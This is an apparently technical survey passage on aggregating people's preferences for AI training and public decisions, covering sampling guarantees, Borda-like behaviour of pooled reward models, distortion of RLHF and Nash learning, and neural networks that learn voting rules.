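A large sample gives a good estimate of the average score, but the resulting decision can still fail Arrow's conditions. Qiu restates these conditions for mechanisms that use only a sample. In the list below, "almost certainly" means with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. The two weak conditions apply when every combination of rankings is a candidate.

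- Probabilistic Pareto efficiency: take two candidate profiles that differ only in the order of two options on one issue. If everyone in the population prefers the same one of the two options, the mechanism almost certainly does not return the profile that ranks it lower.
- Probabilistic non-dictatorship: no group smaller than half the population can dictate the order of two options in both directions, whatever everyone else wants.
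- Weak probabilistic independence of irrelevant alternatives: suppose two populations differ only in their views on one issue, and the same share of each prefers option A to option B. The mechanism almost certainly puts A and B in the same order for both populations.
- Weak probabilistic convergence: unless the population splits exactly in half between A and B, the mechanism almost certainly settles on one order for them. This need not be the majority's order.

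Every mechanism in the framework satisfies non-dictatorship, because the sampled pairs do not include people's names. If one group could dictate the result, so could another group of the same size that wanted the opposite.

Under the weak impossibility theorem, no mechanism satisfies the other three conditions for every population when there are three or more options. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, with everyone in a bloc agreeing, and treats each bloc as one voter in Arrow's theorem. An odd number of blocs can't tie, so the convergence condition forces the mechanism towards a fixed result as the sample grows. The mechanism would then be a voting rule that Arrow proved impossible.

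The cycle from the first section, in which each use of the vacant lot loses to one of the others, shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose each of the three rankings in the cycle is held by a third of the population, so that two thirds of people prefer the park to housing. If the mechanism scores a ranking by the share of pairs it puts in the same order as people's own rankings, the three rankings tie for the best population score, and chance differences in the sample decide which one wins. The park finishes above housing in about two samples out of three, however many people the council asks.

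The strong theorem covers restricted sets of candidates, where a decision on one issue may limit the decisions on others. An ordering of two options, such as A above B, is privileged if the mechanism is always free to adopt it. This means that swapping A and B in any candidate profile that ranks B above A, with everything else unchanged, gives another candidate. An issue is cyclically privileged if privileged orderings form a loop through at least three options, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Qiu proves that if A above B and B above C are privileged, then so is A above C. It follows that both orderings of any two options on such a loop are privileged.

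Qiu illustrates this with a jury that ranks three outcomes, acquittal, community service and prison, for each of three defendants. A is charged with a $5,000 burglary, B with a $50,000 burglary, and C with fraud. The jury considers it unfair to punish A more harshly than B. Moving a lighter outcome up A's ranking can never break this rule, but moving a heavier one up might. A's privileged orderings are therefore acquittal above community service and community service above prison, and B's are the reverse. Neither set forms a loop. C's case has nothing to do with the burglaries, so the jury can rearrange C's outcomes freely. Every ordering of them is therefore privileged, which makes C's case cyclically privileged. The town's vacant lot is also cyclically privileged if its use doesn't affect any other decision.

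Strong probabilistic independence and strong probabilistic convergence extend the earlier conditions to any set of candidates, but apply only to pairs of options for which both orderings are privileged. Strong independence also lets the two populations differ on other issues. The theorem is that no mechanism can satisfy both conditions and Pareto efficiency for every population if even one issue is cyclically privileged. Qiu proves a weaker converse by constructing, for each pattern of privileged orderings without such a cycle, at least one set of candidates and a mechanism that satisfies all three conditions. Whether every set of candidates without a cycle has such a mechanism is an open question.

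### Many votes from the same people

Qiu's bounds assume that each pair is drawn independently. Real consultations collect many votes from each person, and these votes are correlated. For example, someone who distrusts the council may disagree with most of a profile's answers. The usual correction is Leslie Kish's design effect. If each person casts $n$ votes and any two votes by the same person have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent votes.

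For 500 people who cast 20 votes each, with a within-person correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. The 10,000 votes therefore carry about as much information as 2,080 independent ones, which is slightly too few for a list of 1,000 candidates. Asking the same people more questions barely helps, because 500 people with this correlation can never provide more information than 2,500 independent votes. One vote from each of 10,000 people would provide 10,000 independent votes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) likewise find, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, that one comparison per rater minimises their bound for models that adapt to individuals.

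Putting 2,080 into the counting formula is only a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes independent observations and the design effect corrects only the variance. A safer method treats each person as one observation, using the share of their 20 votes that a profile agrees with. If each person's questions are drawn separately at random, these shares are independent, and the formula applies with $n = 500$. For 1,000 candidates, it guarantees an error of at most about 10 points instead of 5, however correlated each person's votes are.

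Correlation between people has the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies Kish's formula to chatbot raters who share an employer, a region and working conditions. With a correlation of 0.05 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. But nobody has directly measured this correlation, so the real number could be much higher or lower than 91.

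Even a tiny correlation between judgements matters if it extends to all raters, as it might when they all follow the same instructions. By the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a correlation of 0.001 across all judgements limits the effective sample to 1,000, so collecting more data could never raise it to the 2,120 in the earlier example.

Votes on the same question are related too. Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, model each observation as a mean plus a row effect, a column effect and noise. In the town's table, the rows are people and the columns are questions. Suppose all 500 people answer the same 20 questions, people account for a fifth of the variance as before, and questions account for a further tenth. The variance of the average, as a share of the variance of one vote,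 is

$$\frac{0.2}{500} + \frac{0.1}{20} + \frac{0.7}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0055$$

so the 10,000 votes are worth only about 180 independent ones. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 questions. If those 20 are the council's whole agenda, the middle term disappears. If they stand for a larger set of questions, the council needs more questions much more than it needs more voters. Gao and Owen give the example of Netflix, whose data set has about 100 million ratings but only about 18,000 films. For quantities that depend mostly on the film, they suggest an effective sample near 18,000, and perhaps as low as 2,000 in an extreme case because some films have far more ratings than others.

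Learning is still possible with data like these. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) proves that, under suitable conditions, the largest gap over all candidates shrinks to zero as a table grows, even when its entries share rows and columns. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a bound for personas crossed with prompts. Its complexity term depends on the number of personas or the number of prompts, whichever is smaller.

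### New issues from a different source

The guarantee covers new issues only if they come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose a profile agrees with 70 per cent of votes on the kinds of issue in the sample, and a fifth of next year's issues are of a kind not in the sample. Its agreement next year could be from 56 to 76 per cent, and a larger sample of the old kinds of issue wouldn't narrow that range. On Polis, the distribution depends on which statements participants choose to write, so a group that submits many similar statements gives its topic more weight.

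Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, also use learning theory, but they assume that all the voters are known and only the issues are sampled. They place statements on a line, assume that each voter approves of everything within one interval, and look for the interval with the highest net agreement. The intervals have a pseudo-dimension (the equivalent of the VC dimension for numerical scores) of 2. For 100 voters and a 1 per cent chance of error, their formula still requires more than 100 billion sampled statements, because the result must be within 0.01 of the best on a scale that runs to 100. In simulations, fewer than 140,000 were enough in most cases.

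Asking only some of the voters about each statement quickly made the results worse. This isn't surprising, because the target was so strict and the simulated voters' intervals were independent, so one voter's answers didn't help predict another's. Blair and colleagues expect less damage when opinions are correlated. Choosing the questions well helped far more. Their procedure searched for the two ends of each voter's interval and could handle 100,000 statements with just over 30 questions per voter.

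*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a single fixed distribution. The learner sees several tasks, each with its own distribution of examples and its own standard of success. The theory concerns how many tasks the learner must see to do well on others from the same family. A council could treat each past consultation as one task, but it would still have to assume that the next consultation resembles the earlier ones.

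### Very large models

Counting candidates also shows why these bounds give little information about large language models. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and at the 5 per cent values used above, the formula requires about 2.2 trillion independent comparisons. A model trained on fewer comparisons may still generalise well, because the bound has to cover the worst possible setting, which training may never reach. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a linear model for which the largest gap, over all models no bigger than the fitted one, grows without limit. For systems such as large language models, only a test on held-out people and issues can show how well the result generalises.

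The bounds become useful again if the developer keeps the model fixed and chooses only a written instruction for it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* bounds the complexity of this choice using the prompt's length and the vocabulary's size. For a prompt of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the counting formula requires about 116,000 pairs. A survey of that size would be large but feasible. The formula applies only if the model wasn't trained on the same votes.

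### Minorities

Average agreement can be high while some people lose every time. Suppose 80 per cent of the population holds one set of views on 50 issues and the other 20 per cent holds the opposite view on all of them. The profile with the highest population utility sides with the majority on every issue, so it agrees with 80 per cent of all votes but none of the minority's. A larger sample would only confirm that this profile has the highest utility. Ding and colleagues prove a similar result about dividing a budget for human labels. Maximising average accuracy can leave one group with accuracy close to zero, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum requirement. Giving some groups more weight can fix this, but somebody has to choose the weights.

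*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) replaces average agreement with the proportional veto core. Under this criterion, a fifth of the population can block an option if they all rank it below the same set of more than four fifths of the options. The number of samples needed to find an option that approximately meets the criterion doesn't depend on the number of voters.

In the example above, the minority can block the majority's favourite profile because it prefers every other profile. If people rank profiles by the number of issues they agree with, and all $2^{50}$ profiles are candidates, the only profiles that no group can block give the majority 28 issues and the minority 22. The minority gets more than a fifth of the issues because most of the possible profiles are close to an even split, and whether a group can block a profile depends on how many profiles it likes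 less. Average agreement drops from 80 to about 54 per cent.

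## What does a single preference model trained on pooled judgements converge to?

The council can use the sample sizes in the last section to judge how closely a sample's result matches the population's under a given rule, but not whether the rule is the right one. In the vacant lot example, a Bradley-Terry model put housing first even though no data were missing and a majority preferred the park. Suppose the whole town divides as those five people did, so that 60 per cent rank park > housing > market and 40 per cent rank housing > market > park. Each cell below is the share of residents who prefer the row's option to the column's.

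| | Park | Housing | Market | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Housing | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Market | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.2 |

The park wins both of its contests, but housing has the highest average. This average is the Borda count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled model ranks options by their Borda counts when the differences between people are hidden. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

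The proof starts from the scores that fit the data best. At that point, no small change to option $a$'s score $r_a$ improves the fit, and for the Bradley-Terry model this means that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for $a$, and the right side adds up the real win rates for $a$. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must be in the same order as the real totals. For the vacant lot, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for housing, 1.24 for the park and 0 for the market. The model predicts that housing beats the park 58 per cent of the time and the market 82 per cent of the time. The real figures are 40 and 100 per cent, which have the same average as the predictions, 70 per cent.

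The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for every option. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. The limited number of comparisons matters least, since collecting more only brings the model closer to the Borda order.

### Which options people compare

The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a more general version, in which the developer draws both options in each comparison from some distribution. An option's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random draw, with a draw against itself counting as a tie. If the market makes up a share $w$ of the draws, housing's score minus the park's is $0.5w - 0.1$. The market can't win, but its share determines which of the other two does. Housing wins if that share is more than a fifth, and the park wins if it is less, including when the council asks only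 about the park and housing.

Duplicates have the same effect. Suppose the council lists four almost identical park designs, and residents are indifferent between them. The market is now one option in six, and the park designs beat housing. Chatbot developers face this problem constantly, because a language model tends to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The correction depends on how similarity is measured, so somebody has to decide which answers count as the same.

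Many developers clean their data by asking several raters about each pair and keeping only the majority's answer, which can also change the rule. According to the survey, training on such labels ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, and the park comes first. That result assumes the labels match the population's majority. With three random raters per pair, the park wins about 65 per cent of its labels and housing still has the higher average. With five, the park wins about 68 per cent and overtakes housing.

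### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for four fifths of users and raises it by 20 units for the rest. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but answers that include the information lose four comparisons out of five, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

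The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options, then averages these percentiles across people. A response that changes someone's life therefore counts for little more than one they slightly prefer to everything else. This also limits the influence of people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage.

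They also prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the pooled model ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This assumption might be reasonable if raters agree about what is good but make random mistakes. It fails for the Pell Grant, because opinions about it differ much more than opinions about most other content. Without such an assumption, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

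Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. If the park's supporters claimed to prefer the market to housing, housing's average win rate would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and the park would win.

### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a training method can lose. Like the work on citizens' panels, they use a worst-case ratio called distortion, but theirs divides the highest achievable average utility by the average utility of the method's choice. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and prefers $x$ to $y$ in a comparison with probability

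$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means that people choose their preferred option more reliably. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for every population and any number of options, however many people take part. If someone faced with a worthless option and a perfect one picks the worthless one 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

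Their proof uses a population with one special option. For example, at $\beta = 4.6$, about 2.3 per cent of people value that option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and it is impossible to tell from the data which option is special. Yet its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other option.

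The table gives the distortion of two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback uses win rates directly, without fitting a score. The last column shows the distortion under a restriction, common in practice, that keeps the trained chatbot's responses statistically close to the original's.

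| Method | No restriction | Chatbot kept close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Above $D$ and at most $D^2$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |

At $\beta = 4.6$ and without the restriction, Nash learning guarantees at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. The proved guarantee for RLHF is 18 per cent, though its true worst case may be better.

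The restriction hurts RLHF because the reward model may have learned its scores from comparisons with responses that the restriction keeps rare. Suppose 96 per cent of people value response $a$ at 0.22, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, and the other 4 per cent value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. The original chatbot almost never produces $c$, so the restriction keeps it rare. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly always compared with $c$, $b$ wins 4.9 per cent of its comparisons and $a$ wins 4.6 per cent of its own. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, and training pushes the chatbot towards $b$, although $a$ has more than five times the average utility.

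In this example, the compared responses come from a very different source than the chatbot's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sources match. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. All of these results describe the worst possible population for a single prompt, so they don't show how much utility a typical chatbot loses, or how well its training carries over to new prompts.

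### When options share features

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it can't change one response's score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. Retraining only the final layer of a reward model is an example.

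They check two conditions. Pareto optimality, familiar from Arrow's theorem, requires the model to rank one response above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model is able to produce it. When each option's score can be set freely, Bradley-Terry training meets the first condition but fails the second, as the vacant lot example shows. When scores are calculated from weighted features, it can fail both, even if everyone supplies a complete ranking. The same is true of almost any convex loss function, which developers generally prefer because it is easy to minimise.

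An adapted version of their proof shows how a model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the two features are detail and clarity, and three answers have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority wants more detail and cares even more about clarity. The minority wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about clarity. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, so the model gives detail a positive weight and clarity a weight of zero. Suppose each answer also has a close copy, and the copy of the third has slightly less detail and slightly more clarity. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less detailed. But this small difference barely affects the overall fit, so the weights hardly change and the model ranks the copy below the original.

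Real raters rarely all agree, so this matters mainly as a warning that the features can override even a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes among those the features allow in that place, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, which is realistic for a short list of options but not for everything a chatbot might write. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that accepts incomplete preferences and violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model, though violations are still possible.

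### Learning as a game

In the pooled comparisons for the vacant lot, the park beats housing by 60 to 40. The model loses this information when it reduces the three win rates to a single score for each option. Nash learning keeps the win rates and treats the choice as a game. Two players each pick an option, and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer their option minus the share who prefer the other player's. The solution is a way of picking, possibly at random, that no opponent can beat on average.

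When the list of options is finite and the chatbot can move any distance, this solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that the mathematician Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If one option beats each of the others, the lottery always chooses it, so the town gets the park. In the cycle from the first section, the lottery gives each use of the lot a one-third chance.

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) describes a simple procedure, due to Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, that finds such a lottery. The procedure starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. It repeatedly draws two balls, asks a random person which option they prefer, and replaces the losing ball with another of the winning kind. Occasionally it replaces a ball with a random one, so that no option disappears for good. Under some technical assumptions, the mix of balls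 approaches the maximal lottery. Heymann replaces the urn with a neural network that takes information about each user as input, but has tested this only on a small artificial example.

Nash learning needs a model that predicts the winner between any two responses, and a setting where random answers are acceptable. Random answers may suit a chatbot better than a town that can build only once. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities, since the lottery always picks the park, which 40 per cent of residents rank last.

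### Recording who gave which judgement

Win rates are the same whether everyone in a town is indifferent or the town splits evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Recording who made each comparison doesn't help if each rater makes only one. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover how preferences are distributed if preferences depend on known features in a simple way. The developer could then combine those preferences using any rule, including one that gives extra weight to the people who are worst off.

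Knowing which groups raters belong to can help even when each rater makes only one comparison. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that approaches the bound $D$ for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the chatbot is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

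The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer must know people's groups both in training and in use, and different groups may get different answers. This works for coffee or chatbots, but not for the vacant lot, where everyone has to share one decision. Reward models for individual users take the same idea further, and depend on how well a model can predict the preferences of people who have given few judgements.

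### Ensembles of reward models

A developer that hasn't recorded raters' identities can still train a pluralistic model (one that represents a range of views). Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by giving each response a distribution of scores. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each response's distribution cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

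*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble, which is a weighted set of reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the vacant lot, two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough, one for each ranking.

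An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the average squared difference between these shares is at most $\varepsilon$. For any population whose preferences the reward models can express, there is such an ensemble with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models. If we pick $k$ people at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences, the share of them who prefer one response to another has an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ people gives an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble. For a typical error of ten percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 25 models suffice, whatever the size of the population. But computing a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every population share known, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

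They also prove a generalisation guarantee for new people and new prompts, provided both come from the same distributions as the training data. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models times the VC dimension of their comparisons, with large constants. By their formula, keeping the generalisation error below 0.05 for four models that each weigh ten features takes more than 30 million comparison questions, each put to several people, so in practice the evidence for generalisation has to come from tests.

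In Halpern and colleagues' experiments, each new model concentrated on the comparisons that the existing ensemble predicted worst. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the split of opinion on held-out prompts better than any single model that always predicts one winner. This is a fairly weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts percentages. One of the datasets used scores from other models instead of human raters. Without rater identities, they also couldn't test the ensembles on held-out people. The method needs several judgements of each pair, and these datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10.

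Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can misrepresent what people want most, because different mixes of rankings can produce the same pairwise data. If half of a town ranks park > housing > market and the other half ranks the options in reverse, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts housing first. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair also splits evenly, but a third of the town puts housing first.

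### The case for pooling

An ensemble also leaves the developer to make the collective decision, whether by choosing one model, sampling one at random, showing users several answers or blending them into one. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer needs a compromise, as does a town deciding how to use one vacant lot, and Borda is a reasonable way to find one. It favours options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though critics say this rewards blandness.

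Borda can also do better than majority rule on average utility. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, housing gives the town an average of 0.7 and the park only 0.6. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but here it would choose the park. Borda counts also tolerate some kinds of error in predicting individual preferences. A pooled model needs only one comparison from each rater, doesn't need to know who the raters are, and uses a single network that can score any new response.

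These arguments support Borda when somebody has chosen the list of options deliberately. In ordinary chatbot training, the list is whatever responses a language model produced. A developer who wants to defend the result as a fair compromise also has to justify that list, because changing how often it includes an option with no chance of winning can change which option wins.

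## Can a voting rule be learned from examples, and does it work on new elections?

The vacant lot becomes a park under majority voting and housing under the Borda count, and more data about residents can't settle which rule the council should use. But a council that can't state its rule may still recognise the right outcome for a particular set of ballots. It could then collect examples, each with a full set of ballots and the winner it considers right, and look for a rule that fits them all. In *The learnability of voting rules*, Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009) worked out how many examples this takes for two families of rules.

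### Scoring rules and knockouts

A scoring rule gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, and a higher place never gets fewer points than a lower one. With three options, we can fix first place at 1 point and last place at 0, so the only number to learn is the value $s$ of second place. Plurality sets $s$ to 0 and Borda sets it to ½. On the five ballots for the vacant lot, the park gets 3 points and housing gets $2+3s$, so $s$ must be more than a third if the council thinks housing should win, and less than a third if it thinks the park should.

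Each new example can narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the fitted value is too high and gives the wrong winner in more than 5 per cent of elections. Then none of the $n$ examples fell in that 5 per cent, and the probability of this is at most $0.95^n$. The same bound applies if the value is too low. Since $2 \times 0.95^{72}$ is just under 0.05, 72 examples are enough to get at least 95 per cent of new elections right, with 95 per cent confidence, however many people vote in each.

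For $m$ options, Procaccia and colleagues show that a version of the VC dimension for more than two outcomes lies between $m-3$ and $m$. The general result in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) implies that the number of examples needed is roughly this dimension divided by the error rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. A computer can also find the points easily, because each example only requires the winner to score at least as high as every other option.

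Knockout rules, known as voting trees, can be much harder to learn. Options meet in pairs, the majority's choice advances, and the same option can appear in several places in the draw. If the draw can be any size, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of options. For 42 options and a 5 per cent error rate, the proof of Procaccia and colleagues implies that at least about 1.3 million are needed. Small draws need far fewer. With eight options and at most eight places, counting the possible draws shows that about 560 examples are enough. Rules for electing committees from approval votes also need few examples, according to *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021), though the paper doesn't prove that a computer can find the right rule efficiently.

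All these results assume that the council's judgements follow some rule in the family, and that new elections come from the same distribution as the examples. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that when there are many voters and options, for almost every possible voting rule, no scoring rule or small tree can match it on much more than half of all elections. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because most of those rules pick winners arbitrarily and nobody would want to use them.

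### Learning from a decision-maker's choices

If the council knows how much each person would benefit from each option, it can learn a social welfare function instead of a voting rule. Such a function combines everyone's utilities into one number. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a family called power means:

$$M(u) = \left(\sum_{i} w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

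Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is that person's weight. When $p$ is 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the worst-off people count for more, until at minus infinity only the lowest utility matters. Suppose a planner who weights two people equally prefers a project that gives each a utility of 2 to one that gives them utilities of 4 and 1. The two projects tie at $p=0$, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, so the planner's $p$ must be negative.

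When many people are affected, the better project can switch back and forth as $p$ changes, so each choice gives less information about $p$. The number of choices needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of people, $d$, if their weights are known, and as $d\log d$ if the weights also have to be learned. For 18 people, the upper bound on the VC dimension is about 10 with known weights and about 610 with learned weights. Even with known weights, the explicit bound requires about 18 million choices to come within five percentage points of the lowest possible error rate. If 10 per cent of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the number required rises by a factor of about 1.6, and at 40 per cent it rises by a factor of 25.

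Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on utilities estimated for 18 people involved with an American food-donation nonprofit. They set $p$ and the weights, generated noisy choices from them, and recovered the weights more accurately as the data grew and the noise fell. Their estimates of $p$ were less stable when the true value was negative, as it would be for a planner who favours the worst-off. Because the choices were simulated, the experiment doesn't show that the nonprofit's real decisions follow any power mean. The method also takes the utilities as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate them.

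### Neural networks as voting rules

A neural network can represent far more rules than these families contain. Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, use networks that ignore the order of the voters. The simplest, DeepSets, passes each ballot through the same small network, pools the results, for example by adding them up, and passes the total through a second network that picks the winner. Shuffling the ballots doesn't change a sum, and a sum can have any number of terms, so the network treats voters alike and accepts electorates of any size. Scoring rules already have this form, since they convert each ballot to points, add up the points, and pick the candidate with the highest total. The paper's other designs, including the Set Transformer, also compare ballots with each other.

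Each network was trained on about 20 million artificial elections with 2 to 99 voters and up to 29 options. The table shows the percentage of elections in which the Set Transformer picked the same winner as the rule it was imitating. The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible and elects the option at the top, but it is very slow to compute exactly.

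| Rule | 2–49 voters | 50–99 voters | 150–199 voters | Real preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Borda | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Kemeny (at most 10 options) | 94 | 94 | 92 | 98–100 |
| Copeland | 83 | 81 | 80 | 98–100 |
| Maximin | 83 | 77 | 74 | 100 |

Doubling the number of voters reduced accuracy only slightly, which makes sense because these rules depend only on the share of voters who hold each ranking. Where accuracy is low, it was already low within the training range. Copeland and maximin depend on one-to-one contests between options. With 29 options there are 406 contests, and misjudging one can change the winner.

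The last column shows results on film ratings, sushi preferences and puzzle rankings, which were not used to train the networks. The scores are high partly because these elections were easier, with three to ten options and apparently clearer winners. An ordinary network, whose output can depend on the order of the voters, also scored at least 96 per cent on them. The experiment therefore shows that a rule learned from hard artificial elections can work on easier real ones, but the reverse might not hold. It doesn't cover elections with more than 29 options, the most the networks can take as input. A council with 30 options would have to enlarge the network and train it again.

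Anil and Bao also trained networks to pick the option with the highest total utility using only the rankings. In one artificial population, the networks found the best option 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Borda and 42 per cent for plurality. The networks had to learn how rankings usually relate to utilities, which depends on the population. The rule that gives the highest total utility on average is a scoring rule in which the points for each place equal the average utility of the options that voters put there.

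For three options in this population, second place is worth exactly a third of a point on the earlier scale, so the park ties with housing. If voters cared about almost nothing except their first choice, second place would be worth close to zero and the park would win. Housing would win if they were nearly indifferent, since second place would then be worth close to half a point. The right winner for the same five ballots therefore depends on the population, and a network trained on the wrong population would choose wrongly with nothing in the ballots to reveal the error. Anil and Bao don't report testing a utility-maximising network on a population other than the one it was trained on.

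### Accurate networks that break the axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, tested whether networks trained to imitate voting rules keep the properties of those rules. Besides Arrow's conditions, they tested anonymity (swapping voters doesn't change the result) and neutrality (renaming the options just renames the winner). Plurality, Borda and Copeland always satisfy both. One network, which is anonymous because it averages over the ballots, matched plurality in 95.4 per cent of elections but was neutral in only 80.5 per cent. In the rest, an option could win or lose because of its position on the list. The two designs that don't average over the ballots often broke anonymity as well.

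An election passes the neutrality test only if the result holds up under all 50 random renamings of the options. If a network with 95.4 per cent accuracy made its mistakes independently, only about 9 per cent of elections would pass. More than that pass, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of elections, probably the close ones. Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew the test elections from the same distributions as the training data, so the networks break these axioms even on familiar kinds of election. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, instead attribute the violations to tests on unfamiliar distributions.

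Accuracy is an average over elections, whereas an axiom applies to every election, including kinds that almost never occur in training. A rule could be 99.9 per cent accurate and still ignore one small neighbourhood's votes whenever they would decide the result, if that happens in only one election in a thousand. An and Du add that training scores the network on each election separately, while many axioms compare the results of two elections. A network that is right about most elections can also be unreliable near a tie, where one ballot can change the correct result.

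Rare cases are a problem for testing too. The networks never chose an option when every voter preferred the same alternative. But if all rankings are equally likely, the chance that 20 voters all prefer one of five options to another is less than 1 in 50,000. Nearly all the elections that tested this must have had only a few voters, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the networks would handle unanimous preferences in a large town.

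Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried two remedies. The first was to add copies of the training elections with the options renamed. This didn't improve neutrality any more reliably than adding the same number of new elections, but it reduced the need for new elections, as some networks stayed about as accurate when only a tenth of their examples were new. The second was to train networks on the axioms themselves, with a penalty for each violation, instead of training them to imitate voting rules. The table shows how often the best of these networks satisfied three of the axioms. That network and the established rules listed always satisfied anonymity and never chose an option that everyone ranked below the same alternative.

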